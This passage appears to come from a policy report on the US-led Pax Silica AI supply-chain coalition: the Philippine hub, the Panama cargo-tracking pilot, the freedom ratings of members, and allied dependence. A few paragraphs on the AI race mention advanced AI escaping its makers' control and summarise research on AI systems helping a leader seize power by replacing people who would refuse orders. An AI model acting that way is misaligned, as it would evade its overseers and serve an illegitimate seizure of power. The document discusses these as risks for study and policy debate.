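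If the whole zone had this status, a Philippine labour inspector might need American consent to visit a factory. But the convention covers land used for a diplomatic mission, and a commercial rare-earth refinery seems unlikely to qualify. The two governments could agree on special rules, but they have not signed a framework for the zone or published a draft, so nobody outside the negotiations can yet say who will police it, tax it or settle its disputes.

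The site makes these questions more sensitive. Clark was one of the largest American air bases overseas until 1991, when Philippine senators voted down a treaty that would have let American forces stay. The Philippine constitution now bans foreign military bases unless the Senate approves a treaty. According to Radio Free Asia's *Proposed US-led tech hub in the Philippines will secure supply chains* (2026), analysts see the hub as a symbolic American return. Smith (2026) argues in *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* that a chip plant is not an air base, and that Filipinos can dispute the terms of cooperation with Washington while taking the threat from Beijing seriously. Helberg's military-sounding name for the zone makes the distinction between a chip plant and a base harder to explain.

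### Water, power and jobs

The Philippine government estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*. That is enough for 600,000 people using 150 litres a day each at home. The hub may use less, because chip factories can recycle much of their water. The main questions are how much fresh water the hub would take in the dry season and which farms or towns use the same source.

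How much electricity the industrial zone at New Clark City needs depends mainly on how many data centres it has. Demand on Luzon, the island that includes the zone and Manila, peaked at about 14 gigawatts in 2024, and the grid operator repeatedly warned of shortages that year. A one-gigawatt data centre, the size of Stargate UAE, would have added about 7 per cent to the peak. A magnet factory or an assembly plant would add far less.

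CEC Philippines' *Pax Silica and the Cost of "Progress"* (2026), a policy brief from an environmental group, argues that the zone would increase demand for mines, power stations, transmission lines and waste dumps elsewhere, and that regulators should assess all of these together with the zone. It also notes that the BCDA acknowledges the site's ecological sensitivity in its own studies. The proposal is reasonable, since a refinery inside the zone might meet every local rule while the mine that supplies it polluted a river in another province.

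Supporters emphasise employment, but their estimates differ widely. The Philippine ambassador to Washington said the project could create up to 300,000 jobs by 2027 (Oliquino, 2026, *Pax Silica in New Clark City Could Create 300,000 Jobs for Filipinos*). The BCDA estimates a little over 130,000. The ambassador's date is unrealistic because companies cannot hire hundreds of thousands of people within a year for a zone that still has no legal framework.

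The jobs may also go to people other than those who need them. The country's outsourcing industry, which includes its call centres, employed more than 1.9 million people in 2025, and AI is already changing their work. Smith wants the government to say which companies will hire, who will pay for training and what Filipino suppliers will be able to do once a foreign investor leaves. The last point matters most for the supply chain, because if foreign companies bring their own machines, engineers and materials, the Philippines will have little power over what the factories on its territory make.

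### Protests and an unsigned agreement

The strongest opposition comes from people who live or farm near the site. Some are Aeta, an indigenous people of Luzon who lived there long before the American base was built. Critics say the project could displace hundreds of Aeta, as well as farmers. A 1997 law gives indigenous communities the right to accept or refuse projects on their ancestral land, so the government may need their consent in addition to a signed agreement with the United States. More than 70 organisations have formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica, which has asked the government to publish the draft agreement.

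In his annual address to Congress on 27 July, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. made the hub a centrepiece of his technology policy. Silvestre (2026), in *Gov't pushes Pax Silica as Marcos Jr. puts project at center*, reports that the government at the time expected to sign the framework in November. Trump's mid-November visit to Manila seemed an obvious occasion to sign it.

*Marcos* (Docot, 2026) cites Human Rights Watch's estimate that about 6,000 people protested in Manila around the visit and that police detained at least 245. Maxwell puts nationwide attendance in the tens of thousands. People also marched in Batac, a city in Marcos's home province. The detainees included journalists covering the protests, and the Philippine Commission on Human Rights said police had at first kept its investigators from seeing them. On 19 November a television station reported the release of 236 people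 pending further investigation. A Manila police spokesman said officers had done nothing wrong in arresting nine protesters who tried to march on the summit venue.

The US ambassador, Lee Lipton, told reporters during the visit that there would be "no signing". Marcos said Pax Silica had not been on the agenda. The White House announced a separate partnership on cloud computing, including a plan to modernise the Philippine armed forces' cloud. Philippine trade officials still aim to finish the framework for the zone by the end of the year.

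The protests may have delayed the agreement, or the governments may not have finished negotiating. The presidential palace has invited students to submit a position paper to start a dialogue, but as Smith points out, people cannot comment meaningfully on an agreement they cannot read. The American side has mostly responded with a commercial argument. Helberg contrasts the zone with China's Belt and Road, a programme of state-backed infrastructure abroad, and says private companies will make the zone pay for itself. That may reassure taxpayers, but it does not address farmers' concerns about where the water will come from.

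### How the Panama cargo system would work

The planned system, which the State Department calls a "Silicon Highway", would track AI equipment, semiconductors and critical minerals, and let approved shipments through customs faster. Helberg said he chose Panama for the cargo pilot after visiting in May and because its government was interested, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*. About 3 per cent of the world's maritime trade passes through the Panama Canal.

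Suppose a South Korean company ships 400 servers through Panama. The system would check them in four stages:

1. Software would collect the papers that the law already requires, such as the cargo manifest and the importer's advance declaration of the buyer, seller and goods. The shipper could add optional documents, such as an invoice.
2. An AI model would compare these records, look for anything unusual and give the shipment a risk score. It might notice, for instance, that the declared weight fits only 300 servers.
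3. Inspectors would add X-ray images and detailed photographs. AI models would search them for the wrong goods, wrong quantities or unexpected densities.
4. The companies handling the cargo would record its movements in a signed log, from the freight depot to the destination port.

In a common design for cryptographically signed logs, a port operator's computer reduces each entry to a short code called a hash and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the entry and whether it has changed since. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, so an altered entry would no longer match the hash stored in the next. The State Department asks for a log that nobody can change but leaves the design to applicants.

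A signed entry can still be false, because the signature only proves who made it. A warehouse worker could remove 50 servers and then sign for 400. Inspectors further along the route would catch this only if they compared the goods with the earlier images. The log also ends at the destination port, although the department hopes eventually to track goods to their final use. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia received servers and sent them on to China. A perfect log of the first journey would not have shown that onward shipment.

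### Trusted shippers and false alarms

Companies whose goods pass the checks could join a register of trusted shippers, and customs officers in participating countries could then send those companies' cargo through a "Fast Lane". The AI's score would inform the officers' decisions but would not replace their legal authority. A busy officer is likely to follow the score most of the time, so its accuracy matters a great deal.

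Most alarms will be false if smuggling is rare. Suppose one shipment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the system catches 95 per cent of fraudulent shipments while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of honest ones. Out of 100,000 shipments, it would flag 95 fraudulent ones and almost 2,000 honest ones, so more than 95 per cent of flagged shipments would be honest. The State Department has not published a required error rate, so the real numbers could be much better or worse.

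Honest shippers therefore need a way to correct mistakes, but neither the funding notice nor the U.S. Department of State's replies to applicants, *Questions and Answers* (2026), provides one. A company in Panama could presumably challenge a customs decision under Panamanian law, but it might have more trouble challenging a low score or its absence from the register, particularly if the model's developer treats the scoring method as a trade secret. The final agreement with the developer could add an appeal procedure.

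The developer might also have a stake in the results. One applicant asked whether a logistics company could score its competitors' cargo. The department replied that applicants must disclose shipping businesses and similar interests, and that it would add any necessary safeguards to the award, so a logistics company can still apply.

The system would also give American officials power through the data it holds. The department presents it as an alternative to a rival's "insecure national transportation and logistics platform", almost certainly LOGINK, a Chinese state system that many ports use to share shipping data. But the American system would hold similar information, and the department would keep rights to use intellectual property created under the project. Officials could learn which partner buys which chips from whom. Farrell and Newman described this panopticon effect in banking.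 Panama's government would be wise to settle who can see the data before connecting its customs service.

Panama already has a commercial system that does some of this work. According to WCO News, the magazine of the World Customs Organization, the country's largest logistics operator uses an AI platform that identifies drivers by their biometric data and links them and their vehicles to the cargo. The platform was a response to drug smuggling in Panama, which seized more than 95 tonnes of cocaine in 2023. When an applicant asked whether the Silicon Highway would build on such systems, the department said it would connect to software that ports and shippers already use. That would be cheaper than building a new system, but it could give the existing supplier an advantage.

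### Pax Pass and the missing award

At the June summit, Helberg announced Pax Pass, a platform that would start in Panama and combine cargo verification with AI risk assessment. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports the announcement and a commitment of $50 million in foreign assistance. The Silicon Highway has the same pilot country, functions and budget, so the two are probably the same project. But the funding notice does not use the name Pax Pass, and the department has not explained whether the name refers to the whole system or just the fast-lane service.

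The department planned to make one to three awards, worth up to $50 million in total, with work starting on 30 September. Applications closed on 20 August, and unsuccessful applicants were due to hear by 30 November. The Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs' online listing, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), shows expected funding of $0 and no winner, but officials last updated it before the deadline, so it is weak evidence of the outcome.

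As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm a recipient, a binding commitment of funds or the start of work. On 3 December, its *Inside the Proposed $50 Million Silicon Highway* (2026) still listed the recipient's identity as an unanswered question. The department may have chosen a recipient without announcing it, but there is no public evidence that it has.

A late start would also delay the system's expansion. The winner would have about 24 months to finish the work, and the department expects to choose more countries after about 12 months if the pilot succeeds. If work began in January 2027, the department would choose the second group of countries in early 2028. The list of possible partners includes Taiwan, Vietnam, Indonesia and Turkey, none of which has signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so a country may be able to join the cargo system without joining Pax Silica.

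### What the first year produced

Helberg called Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" at the June summit, according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). Its actions so far are mostly preparations, and the State Department's diplomats have been much more successful at recruiting members than at starting projects. The department has tested its concierge service for allied governments buying American AI chips, held a competition for the cargo project and announced the Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University.

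One year is too soon to expect factories. TSMC needed more than four years to bring its first Arizona fab into volume production, and MP Materials expects its second magnet plant to take three. But governments can sign contracts much faster than companies can build. The Defense Department's agreement with MP specified a recipient, a price and a period of support, which allowed the company to plan its plant. None of the three Pax Silica projects has a public agreement with those details.

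The cargo system has the best chance of producing something useful soon. Fifty million dollars is a substantial budget for software, and the developer can use existing customs data and equipment. The fund's results depend on how much its wealthy partners invest. The Philippine zone will probably take longest, because someone will still have to supply water and power and reach an agreement with the people who live there after the governments sign a framework.

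## Whether the trusted states are free, and how far they depend on the United States

Most members of Pax Silica are democracies, although the early group is less free than the countries that joined later. All the members depend on American technology that the US government can withhold, and a few supply things it would struggle to replace.

### How free the signatories are

Freedom House, an American research organisation, gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, then labels it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Official announcements and press reports agree on 23 signatory countries, besides the European Commission. According to Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*, 17 of them were Free in 2026, three Partly Free and three Not Free. Some lists also include Portugal, which is Free, and Paraguay and El Salvador, which are Partly Free. El Salvador's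 score fell by five points in a year, one of the largest declines Freedom House recorded.

| Signatory | Score out of 100 | Status | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 62 | Partly Free | Chip designers, electronics assembly |
| Philippines | 58 | Partly Free | Testing and basic packaging, nickel |
| Singapore | 48 | Partly Free | Older chips, packaging, a shipping hub |
| Qatar | 25 | Not Free | Natural gas, helium, investment |
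| Kazakhstan | 23 | Not Free | Minerals, power for planned data centres |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | Not Free | Investment, energy, data centres |

Byrappa and colleagues name Singapore as the main contributor of older chips and India as the main contributor to final assembly. They value Qatar and the United Arab Emirates chiefly for their money. The United States also has critical-minerals agreements with the Philippines and the Emirates, according to S&P Global's *US signs 11 critical mineral frameworks, MOUs to strengthen supply chain* (2026).

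None of these six countries has a chokepoint by Fishman's test. The hardest-to-replace stages are in the Netherlands (97 points), Japan (96), Taiwan (93), South Korea (83) and the United States (81), all rated Free. A coalition made up only of free states could therefore keep its strongest positions, provided it included Taiwan. But Taiwan still takes part as a non-signatory. Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that it sent its deputy minister of digital affairs, Isabel Hou, to the June summit.

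*Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025) described the founding group as Washington's AI "inner circle". The ten countries that signed first, and that also signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, are less free on average than the 13 that signed later, with an average score of 67 compared with 84. The later group scores higher because most of its members are European or Latin American democracies.

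The freedom rating of the United States, which leads the group, is falling, as the South African broadcaster eNCA reports in *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index*. Among the signatories that Freedom House rates Free, only Israel scores lower than the United States. Israel's score of 73 excludes the West Bank (22) and Gaza (2), which Freedom House rates separately.

Other indices would classify some of these states differently. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has called India an electoral autocracy since 2021, meaning that its elections are not free and fair enough to make it a democracy. Freedom House's separate index of internet freedom rates South Korea Partly Free. Qatar, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are autocracies by any of these measures.

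### Three membership tests

A coalition would have different members depending on whether it chose them by their type of government, their alignment against China or their useful capabilities.

| Test | Who would qualify | Who would not | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of government (only states rated Free) | Taiwan, Canada, France, Brazil | India, Singapore, the Philippines, Qatar, Kazakhstan, the Emirates | India's electricity and engineers; Gulf money and fast construction |
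| Alignment against China | Taiwan, Japan, Australia | Kazakhstan, Brazil, probably the Gulf states | Minerals, and any country that wants to trade with both sides |
| Useful capability | Taiwan, Canada, Indonesia, Vietnam | Members with little to supply | No protection against an unreliable supplier |

The Biden administration came closest to organising technology policy around democracy. The White House's *Advancing Technology for Democracy at Home and Abroad* (2023) describes how, at the second Summit for Democracy, the administration extended a digital-rights programme to six more countries and took the chair of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes rights on the internet. Neither project needed a factory, so the administration could choose partners by their values without giving up much.

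A supply coalition would lose more by admitting only states that Freedom House rates Free. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, whose Carnegie paper calls for a "compute coalition" of democracies, calculate that the United States and its main allies would pull well ahead of China in electricity generation if India joined them. They count India as a democracy, but the Freedom House rule would exclude it, and the coalition would lose much of that advantage.

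Gulf money looks easier to replace. Norway, a signatory with 99 points, has a sovereign wealth fund twice the size of Saudi Arabia's, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But Norway's rules confine the fund mostly to listed shares and bonds, so it could not simply replace an Emirati fund as the backer of a new refinery.

Kazakhstan shows why alignment is hard to test. Three weeks after signing the Pax Silica Declaration, it became a founding member of the China-sponsored World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Brazil among the other founders. Some lists also put Singapore in both groups, but *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an October 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, counts only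 Kazakhstan.

Kazakhstan has practical reasons to join both Pax Silica and WAICO. RUSI reports that the country's two national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and that the first started late because of a delay over an American export licence. An American company plans a data centre there with 100,000 processors, while China supplies parts of several other layers of the AI stack. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from the Central Asian service of the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, says Kazakhstan has reportedly come under pressure to choose. If it chose China, the United States would lose access to minerals that Helberg wanted enough to propose a joint economic zone.

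Capability best explains which states joined, since the early members brought chips, minerals, energy or money. But it cannot be the only test, because China has more capability than any member except perhaps the United States. In practice Washington looks for capability but vetoes suppliers that China controls.

Some members may qualify mainly as customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as the "front-end" of an effort to promote the American technology stack, which would explain why countries with few factories can join. Bean warns that the initiative will suffer if these partners see no clear benefits.

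The right political test probably depends on the product. A mine in an autocracy mostly poses a risk to supply, but a government can use a large data centre to read its citizens' messages. That is a reason to apply the strictest test to compute and frontier models. Such a test would rule out data centres in the Gulf, where the United States is now planning some of its largest foreign ones.

### Why democracies might want to lead

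Phillips-Robins and colleagues give four main reasons for keeping the centre of AI development in democracies. AI will affect the military balance, so an authoritarian power with better systems could coerce its neighbours. AI could also make repression easier. Dictators have always needed skilled workers, who may demand rights, and soldiers, who may turn against them. Automated work and surveillance would make them less dependent on both.

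The authors also think autocracies are more likely to cause AI accidents, because officials hide bad news and punish dissent. They give Chernobyl and the destruction of the Aral Sea as examples. A close race also puts developers under pressure to neglect safety, so a clear lead would let democracies be more careful. They say they want democracies to advance relative to autocracies, not a faster race overall.

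Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a similar case. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, deny adversaries chips and chip-making machines, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) he argued that chip controls could decide whether China matched the United States at the frontier.

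In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei is more worried about what democracies themselves might do. He rules out using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against a democracy's own citizens. His company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the controls he supports because they hold back its Chinese competitors, and Frazier notes that it asked the Trump administration to strengthen them. This interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

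### What the critics say

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that an entente would start a race nobody could win, because developers do not know how to control an AI much more capable than people. He thought each government should impose safety standards at home for its own protection and then coordinate with the others.

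The disagreement is about which danger is greater. If a highly capable AI would escape its makers' control, it matters little whether they live in California or Shanghai, but if it would obey its owner, the owner's politics matter a great deal. Someone who takes both dangers seriously would want democracies to be ahead and moving slowly, which is roughly the position of Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

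*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple model to show when this is possible. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The chance of a disaster is then 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

A leader whose capability is 0.3 above its only rival's can choose a safety level just below 0.3 and still win, even if the rival takes no precautions. That leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, the leader could cut that chance to about 20 per cent. A larger lead therefore allows more safety, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues say. In the model, hostility between the teams can also increase the danger, which supports Tegmark's objection to rival blocs.

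But nothing forces a leader to use its advantage for safety, and American companies also compete with one another. Rhodium estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months, while the leading American developers often release comparable models within weeks of each other. A company that paused for three months might stay ahead of China and still lose its customers to an American competitor. A lead over China can give companies time for safety work only if a government or an agreement makes all the leading ones use it that way.

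The Trump administration has mostly preferred speed. Vice-President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and the administration's AI Action Plan rejected "onerous regulation". But the same government suspended Fable 5, which shows that it will stop a model when it sees a specific danger. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest steadier measures, including common rules for incident reporting and outside testing. A required testing period shorter than the lead over China would use part of that lead to improve safety.

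*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a very large lead is dangerous because a rival that expected permanent military inferiority might sabotage the leader's AI projects first. Iran's drone strikes in the Gulf have since shown how exposed data centres are. To avoid such an attack, a coalition has to persuade China that it wants an advantage and not total dominance, which Amodei's talk of military superiority makes harder.

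The argument about accidents is weaker than the one about misuse. In 2019, after two crashes, China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the United States, whose regulators had approved the design. Since 2023 China has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, though the rules are largely about political content. Democracies have a clearer advantage after an accident. Congressional investigators published Boeing's internal messages, which helped others learn what had gone wrong. For AI, that advantage depends on companies reporting their failures.

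A democratic lead would also do little for people who already live under repression, because Chinese police can run surveillance software on older chips and open-weight models. The lead would mainly stop China from selling more advanced systems abroad or using them in war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that Gulf governments also want AI for surveillance and social control, so concern about repression is also a reason to place strict conditions on American data centres there.

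Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought apply the argument about dictators to democracies in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A president or company head who wants to seize power illegally needs people to carry out the orders, and those people can refuse. AI systems that obeyed one person could replace them. Elections and courts make this harder in a democracy, but officials still have to enforce election results and court rulings. The decline in the United States' Freedom House scores makes it risky to assume that the country leading a democratic coalition will always remain a reliable democracy.

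The usual reply is that a democratic coalition spreads power among several governments and many companies, each able to resist the others. This would be a safeguard if the other members could resist the United States, which has most of the compute and nearly all the leading models.

Critics also say that excluding China makes it harder to agree on safety, though the Cold War gives some reason to think agreement is still possible. CoCom was still denying the Soviet Union technology in 1972, when Washington and Moscow signed their first treaties limiting nuclear missiles. In November 2024, two years after the United States imposed its chip controls, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

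Missiles were easier to verify, however, because satellites could count their silos, but satellites cannot show what a data centre is training. Inspectors might be able to count the chips and check how they are used, and the allies' control of chip production would help. But China has little reason to accept such inspections from a group that is using the same information to keep chips away from it. The coalition would have to offer something in return, perhaps more access to chips for civilian use.

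### What the allies can deny one another

Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the United States relies on its allies for things that no amount of American investment could quickly replicate. Each side therefore depends on the other, but their threats would take effect at very different speeds.

| Who could act | What it could withhold | When it would hurt | What would discourage it |
|---|---|---|---|
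| United States | Hosted models and cloud services | At once | Lost revenue, and customers who never return |
| United States | New AI chips | When a buyer next needs to expand | Lost sales, and an opening for Huawei |
| Taiwan | Processors and packaging | When new deliveries stop | Need for American arms and support |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | When stocks run out | Large export losses, and reliance on American troops |
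| Japan | Photoresists and wafers | When stocks run out | Lost sales, and reliance on American troops |
| Netherlands | New lithography machines, parts and servicing | Slowly, starting with new fabs | American light sources in ASML's machines |

The US government can stop work already under way in an allied country, whereas its allies can mainly stop American companies from expanding. An allied ministry that lost access to its AI model would notice within seconds, but OpenAI could run its existing data centres for years without another Korean memory chip.

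The allies still have some power, because American AI companies have promised investors rapid growth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the largest American technology companies' spending on compute in 2026 at about $670 billion. South Korea could disrupt much of that planned spending by stopping memory exports, but this would hurt its own biggest companies and anger the United States, which defends it against North Korea, so the threat is not very credible.

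The allies could make their threats more credible by acting together and in small steps. For example, they might agree to delay some shipments if Washington cut off any of them without good reason. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since 2023, lets the EU respond jointly to a country that puts economic pressure on a member state by restricting its trade, investment and services, if enough member states agree. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have no comparable arrangement with Europe, so Washington can deal with each of them separately.

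### Europe's plans for technological sovereignty

Europe has the most ambitious plans to reduce this dependence, but it starts far behind. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) reports that Europe imports more than 80 per cent of its technology stack, and that 74 per cent of EU member states rely at least partly on American cloud providers and only 14 per cent on European ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana.

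The Commission adopted its technological sovereignty package in mid-2026 to change this, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree to any laws it proposes. In April 2025 the Commission set a target of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which would require growth of 17 to 25 per cent a year. It also expects Pax Silica to create new opportunities for European business, so it evidently does not see sovereignty as a reason to stay out of an American initiative.

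The AI gigafactories are the most concrete part of the plan. The EU wants up to five, each with around 100,000 AI chips. Five would have about 500,000 in total, the number that Washington agreed in 2025 to let the Emirates import every year. The €20 billion budget works out at €40,000 per chip, including the building and everything in it, which leaves little room for higher prices. The chips would probably still come from American designers and Taiwanese fabs. The gigafactories would therefore give European governments more control over where their data goes, but not over the supply of hardware.

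Supporters of a more complete "EuroStack" want to invest €300 billion over ten years. That is €30 billion a year, or roughly 5 per cent of what the largest American technology companies are spending on compute in 2026. Public money could achieve more if European governments and companies promised to buy what it funded, but the spending gap is too large for procurement rules to close.

Brookings accepts that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for any country, including the United States, and proposes a "third stack" led by Europe, in which each partner would control the layers where it is strongest. The suggested partners are Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, and ideally the United States. The stack would follow democratic principles, though Freedom House rates only five of those first nine countries Free. Capability seems to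 have influenced this list as much as Washington's.

The proposal is right that Europe needs partners with factories, but it is too optimistic about some of the technology. It suggests that argon-fluoride lithography from Canon and Nikon could replace ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but Chinese fabs are struggling to make advanced chips with deep ultraviolet machines that use argon-fluoride lasers.

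American law would be a bigger obstacle. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington could still restrict a processor designed in France and made in South Korea. A third stack could stop relying on American cloud companies and models fairly soon, but replacing American design software and chip-making machines would take much longer. Brookings itself asks why other countries should choose Europe over partners that have already proved their ability in AI. Europe's best answer would be to promise secure access, which neither superpower does.

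### The warning against strong sovereignty

Frazier thinks pursuing strong AI sovereignty, or a fully domestic stack, would be dangerous even if countries could afford it. Governments would use national security to justify central control, and only the state or very large companies could pay for the infrastructure. Military projects would then take money and researchers from medicine, education and open-source work, and other countries would respond with military projects of their own.

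He offers two remedies. Governments could put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, such as 5 per cent, into independent endowments for civilian AI. They could also sign tiered access agreements under which they share by default and must justify any refusal. Countries that accepted more inspections would get better access, including to scarce chips. The AI Diffusion Framework, by contrast, made restrictions the default for most of the world.

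Europe's current plans do not fit Frazier's description well, since they rely on foreign chips and aim mostly at civilian use. His warning applies more to the United States and China, the two countries closest to having a full stack. It also conflicts with his own prediction that foreign dependence will become politically unacceptable. If the prediction is right, access agreements have to become reliable before voters lose patience with them.

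In *The Architecture of Trust*, Kucik and Botting (2026) write that governments asking for sovereignty want resilience, the power to enforce domestic law, the ability to inspect systems, work for local companies, secure supplies and data protection. A country can get most of these from a foreign supplier if the contract allows audits and the systems follow common standards. They call this "trusted interdependence" and say a democratic technology ecosystem should offer openness, a choice of suppliers and a contractual right to leave.

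A right to switch suppliers is useful only when there is another supplier to switch to. A European bank can use common standards to move from one cloud provider to another, or from a closed model to an open one. But Intel has no alternative to ASML, and the bank's new cloud provider would probably still use Nvidia chips. For products with a single supplier, buyers need a promise of continued supply.

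### Independence, guarantees or reliance on one leader

An ally of the United States can try to build everything itself, share control under binding rules, or rely on American restraint.

| Arrangement | Cost | Why others might believe in it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | Hundreds of billions, plus worse products for years | No foreign government could cut it off | Decades of dependence while it builds |
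| Shared control with guarantees | Stocks, backups and less freedom to use one's own leverage | Penalties agreed in advance | A powerful member could still break the rules |
| Reliance on the United States | Little at first | American companies want customers | Policy can change overnight |

The cost of full independence is easiest to judge as insurance. If Europe spent €30 billion a year to avoid an American cut-off that had a 3 per cent chance of happening each year, the spending would pay off only if the cut-off cost more than €1 trillion, or over 5 per cent of the EU's annual output. A long loss of all American cloud services could plausibly cost that much, but the loss of new AI chips alone probably would not. And €30 billion a year would not buy full independence, since China has spent far longer trying to replace foreign chip technology and still needs ASML.

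Relying on the United States is much cheaper and has worked for most users so far. But it works badly for armed forces, hospitals and banks that cannot stop for several weeks while officials in Washington settle a dispute. These users need only a small part of a country's compute, so a government could give them domestic servers and a local copy of a model without rebuilding the whole stack.

Binding guarantees have a precedent in oil. After the Arab embargo of 1973, a group of mostly Western governments founded the International Energy Agency under a treaty. Members must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net oil imports, and they agreed to share supplies if a shortage reached 7 per cent. Governments could stockpile and share refined minerals and memory chips in the same way, but a treaty would need different rules for hosted AI models, which they could not stockpile.

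One such rule could require six months' notice before a member cut off another's access to chips, cloud services or models. In an emergency, a member could act at once, but it would have to give the others its reasons within days, and an independent panel would decide whether the cutoff could continue. If the member ignored the panel, the others could suspend their own obligations to it. Under this rule Washington could still have suspended Fable 5, but allied governments would have had a formal way to ask why and for how long.

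No treaty can force an American president to keep supplying an ally, and governments often claim national security as an exception to trade rules. A treaty guaranteeing supply would still make a sudden cut-off more damaging to the United States, because the allies would already have agreed on a response. They could delay their own shipments together more easily under a treaty than they could organise retaliation during a crisis.

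Washington would give up some freedom of action and would want something in return. The Dutch and Japanese governments could offer stricter controls on servicing chipmaking machines in China, which American officials have sought for years. Their voters might accept the lost exports in exchange for a guaranteed supply of American chips and models. The MATCH Act would instead impose those controls by American law, without promising either country any American technology.
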